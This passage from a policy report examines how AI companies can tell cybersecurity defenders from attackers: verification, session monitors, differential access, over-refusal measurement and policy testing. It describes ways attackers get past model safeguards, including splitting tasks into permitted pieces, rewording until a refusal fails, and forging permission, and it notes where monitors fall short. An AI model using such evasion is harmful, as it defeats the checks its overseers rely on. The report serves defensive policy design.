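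Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should inspect a target before deciding whether to attack it. They would always allow attacks on practice systems, always refuse them on government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and decide everything else by context. Current models were bad at this. The model examined the target, recognised it as a real system and refused in only 18 of 800 test runs on what looked like live websites. Three of the eight models also refused every request to test a dummy server that carried a real site's address.

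A flat ban on attacking hospitals would also stop the testers that hospitals hire. It seems better to require stronger evidence for such targets, as Anthropic does with its highest tier.

That evidence could come from the owner. An AI company might ask the user to place a code on the server, as website owners do to prove they control a domain, but an intruder who had taken over the server could do the same. A letter of permission is weaker still because, as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone can forge one. The best evidence is probably a sealed test machine that the AI company runs itself, because the company then knows exactly what the model is attacking.

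Verification helps with the fourth question, although attackers can steal a verified account or set up a front company. An account's history and patterns across accounts can supplement it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar sessions from different users and flags a group for closer examination once enough weak signs of misuse accumulate. It caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

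The ordinary traffic in that test came from programming and web tasks, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would treat incident responders. If one ransomware gang hits 50 companies in a week, 50 sets of responders may submit nearly the same malware from 50 accounts, and the monitor could misclassify them as a coordinated attack. An AI company should also avoid treating an empty account history as suspicious, because many people will open an account only after a breach.

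For the last question, Linder and colleagues offer a scale of harm from negligible to catastrophic. The more harm misuse could do, the less suspicion a company needs to justify a block. Experts can disagree about these ratings. An attacker can also split up the work to make each request look mild, so a company has to rate the whole session as well as the latest message.

### Seven requests

The table shows how four kinds of rule would treat seven requests. The capability rule bars writing exploits or malware for anyone. The activity rule follows Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5. The user rule allows every request from verified defenders and refuses everyone else, which is cruder than any real programme. The last column applies the five questions, and its results are a synthesis.

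| Request | Capability | Activity | User | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a captured payload | Allow | Allow | Verified only | Allow for anyone |
| Explain how a sample survives a reboot | Allow | Allow | Verified only | Allow for anyone |
| Write a detection rule | Allow | Allow | Verified only | Allow for anyone |
| Confirm an exploit on an isolated copy | Allow if the exploit already exists | Block | Verified only | Allow on a sealed machine, with verification for dangerous flaws |
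| Turn a log entry into an exploit for unpatched systems | Block | Block | Verified only | Refuse, but help find which of the user's systems need the patch |
| Alter malware to test detection | Block | Block | Verified only | Specialist laboratories only, after review |
| Break into the attacker's server | Allow if it needs no new exploit | Block | Verified only | Refuse for everyone |

The user rule would stop an unverified hospital from decoding a script found on its own server but let a verified firm break into someone else's. The capability rule also misses a case at the bottom of the table, because a victim who finds the attacker's password in the evidence can break in without a new exploit.

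As written, Anthropic's categories correctly allow the three forensic requests and block the break-in. The combined rule changes the result mainly for the isolated copy and the altered malware.

A responder may need to run an exploit on a copy of the server to find out whether the intruders got in that way. If the exploit fails, the intruders may have used another route that is still open. But an attacker could also use an isolated machine to test an exploit safely before using it. The company should base its decision on the severity of the flaw. If the flaw has a patch and a published exploit, the attacker gains very little from the test. For an unpatched flaw in hospital equipment, the company should require verification and evidence that the user is responsible for the equipment.

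The request about the log entry could also be legitimate. An administrator with 300 servers may want to know which ones are vulnerable to the same attack. Checking the software version on each server would identify most of them without producing an exploit that an attacker could use. A tester with permission from a particular owner might need a working exploit, and could apply for a higher tier of access. That permission couldn't cover "unpatched systems" in general, because they have no single owner who could give it.

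Altered malware is the hardest case, because an antivirus company that wants to test whether its product recognises a slightly different sample has as strong a reason to request one as a criminal trying to evade that product. Anthropic prohibits modifying malware because it thinks this helps attackers far more than defenders, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. A harmless file with the same telltale features is often a good enough test, but not for products that monitor how programs behave, so a specialist laboratory may need real variants. Such laboratories can usually wait for a person to review the request.

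The model should not help anyone break into an attacker's server, even someone who is clearly a victim. They don't control the server, and it may be a machine the attacker hijacked from another victim. The model can instead help them preserve the evidence and report the server to its hosting company.

### Answers between yes and no

OpenAI's method trains models to choose among three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. General guidance may be less safe than it looks. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ambiguous requests from several fields, including cybersecurity. Its grading system judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 19% of answers in which the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail.

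Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, slightly less often than high-level ones. Models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests, so the difference doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous. The comparison is also limited because another AI model graded the answers. Still, the results support giving the administrator a thorough way to check 300 servers rather than a vague description of the exploit.

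Another option is to provide analysis but no runnable code. This would leave much forensic work almost unaffected, because a responder needs to know which flaw the intruders used, what they reached and what traces to search for. The limit is a bigger obstacle when someone has to show that a patch works. It shouldn't cover detection rules, which are code but can't attack anything.

A company can also pass a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Fable blocks something. This works if the weaker model can do the job and the user knows about the switch. Cisco Talos suggests that customers set up something similar themselves, using a gateway that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a model they control. It also raises the idea of a model shared by a whole industry, which could help small hospitals that can't run their own, but warns that everyone would need it at once during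 an attack on the industry.

Delayed human review suits planned work, such as a scheduled penetration test. It is little use during a breach, when a slow check amounts to no help. Emergency access could fill that gap. A company that proved control of its domain might get verified status for a few days, with any exploit confined to an isolated machine and a full record kept for reviewers to read afterwards. This design is the report's own synthesis, and it resembles the Wassenaar exemption for incident response, which lets defenders act first while officials keep the right to check.

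Attackers would also claim emergencies. Campbell reports that models seemed somewhat more likely to help students who described damage already under way, but such damage is easy to invent. An emergency should therefore move an applicant to the front of the queue but not expand the list of systems they may attack.

### Should defenders get better tools than everyone else?

Refusal policies mostly specify what to withhold. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that AI developers should also decide whom to help, a strategy it calls differential access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. The choice among these three approaches would depend on what the model can do, how safely the defender can use it, and how much other people rely on that defender.

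Under this scheme, log analysis would probably belong in the first group and exploit writing in the second or third. One of the proposal's four examples would give many security researchers monitored access to exploit generation. In another, a government or similar body would run a powerful model and test other organisations' defences as a service, so clients wouldn't need to use the model themselves. A third, called a rapid response force, is a small group of trusted defenders who would find flaws and try out new tools.

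The proposal's example of managed access includes security providers and critical infrastructure but leaves out small businesses. Excluding them makes sense for finding flaws in widely used software, because one repair protects millions of people, but it makes less sense for investigating breaches, which small businesses also have to do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would go further by requiring identity checks, logging and revocable access for all use of the most capable systems. Requiring these for log analysis would bring back the delay that the first two questions are meant to avoid.

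*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some evidence of what differential access achieves. It compares the large American technology firms that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that couldn't get it. Relative to those firms, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers did not exploit more of the American firms' flaws as a result.

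The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. But if a firm discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half. The result is therefore better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attacks declined. Anthropic also chose the firms, so they may not be typical.

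Giving better tools to selected defenders changes what other defenders can do. Outside researchers had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. They stayed in business, and the software they moved to may have become safer.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues for relying less on refusals and putting more emphasis on responsible use. He accepts refusals for clearly criminal requests but compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends mostly on the person holding it. For reading logs, his approach and the five questions lead to much the same result. For a new exploit, holding the user responsible afterwards is a weak substitute for refusal, because the police may never identify the attacker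 and nobody can take the exploit back.

### How should a company test its policy?

Tests should include pairs of requests that differ only in the point being tested. Uppaal and colleagues built 115 sets, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. For forensic work, a company could ask the model to explain a captured script, then to adapt the same script for use against another organisation. The policy should treat these two requests differently. Other pairs, such as a request with and without an unsupported claim of permission, should get the same answer.

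Rewording a request can also change whether a model answers it safely. When Uppaal and colleagues put each ambiguous request in five different ways, models gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers 25% of the time. Refusals that depend on wording may therefore delay an investigator without stopping an attacker, who can keep rephrasing the request until one version works.

A company also has to measure both how often its model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a small Llama model that refused 99% of harmful requests in encoded form. A model could get that score by recognising the harm or by refusing anything encoded. To tell which, a company has to test it on harmless encoded requests too, and investigators send many of those.

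Existing sets of harmless requests are rather small for this purpose. *PurpCode* (2025) uses one with 750 security-related prompts and another with 589 programming tasks. Even if a model refused none of the 750, its true refusal rate for similar prompts could be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an investigator who sent 6,280 requests could expect about 25 blocks. A company would need nearly 19,000 harmless requests without a refusal to show that such an investigation would probably meet no more than one block.

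Replaying whole investigations would be more useful. A company could run the model on evidence from old breaches whose facts are known, then check whether it identified every stolen password, how long it took and how many times safeguards blocked it. Campbell and colleagues likewise want developers to measure how refusals affect the work itself, and whether models respond properly to authorisation.

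Some of the replayed sessions should turn into attacks halfway through. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes between when the agent first commits to something harmful and when the attack is complete, because an earlier alarm interrupts innocent work and a later one is too late to help. Several monitors were good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, but all of them were poor at locating the harm when an attacker had split up the task. The researchers also allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless sessions. A live safeguard would need a much lower rate, since 10% would mean interrupting one honest investigation in ten.

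Finally, companies should publish how many people appeal blocks, how long decisions take and how often blocks are reversed. A low reversal rate could mean that the blocks were right or that reviewers rarely change their minds. Many defenders will also give up without appealing. Companies should therefore have outside experts review a random sample of blocks, including those nobody appealed.

### Would finer rules give attackers a map?

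Attackers can learn from detailed rules what is allowed. If a company announces that it allows explanations of captured malware, attackers will describe their own malware as captured. They may also split an attack into pieces that are each permitted, as Anthropic's hired testers did with Fable 5.1.

The objection is strongest against rules that depend on wording, because anyone can reword a request. But keeping those rules secret helps less than it might seem, because a determined attacker can find the boundary by sending thousands of requests. A responder has no time to experiment during a breach, so secrecy tends to leave defenders knowing less about the rules than attackers do. Anthropic has published its categories in some detail, and it invites researchers to criticise them and report ways past its safeguards.

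A company can publish what it allows and what evidence it requires while keeping monitoring details private, such as how many suspicious sessions trigger a review. It can also base its most important rules on facts that an attacker can't change by rewording a request. For example, it could announce that it will confirm exploits only on its own sealed machine and report the result without releasing code, and an attacker who read this still couldn't use that machine to break into a hospital's network.
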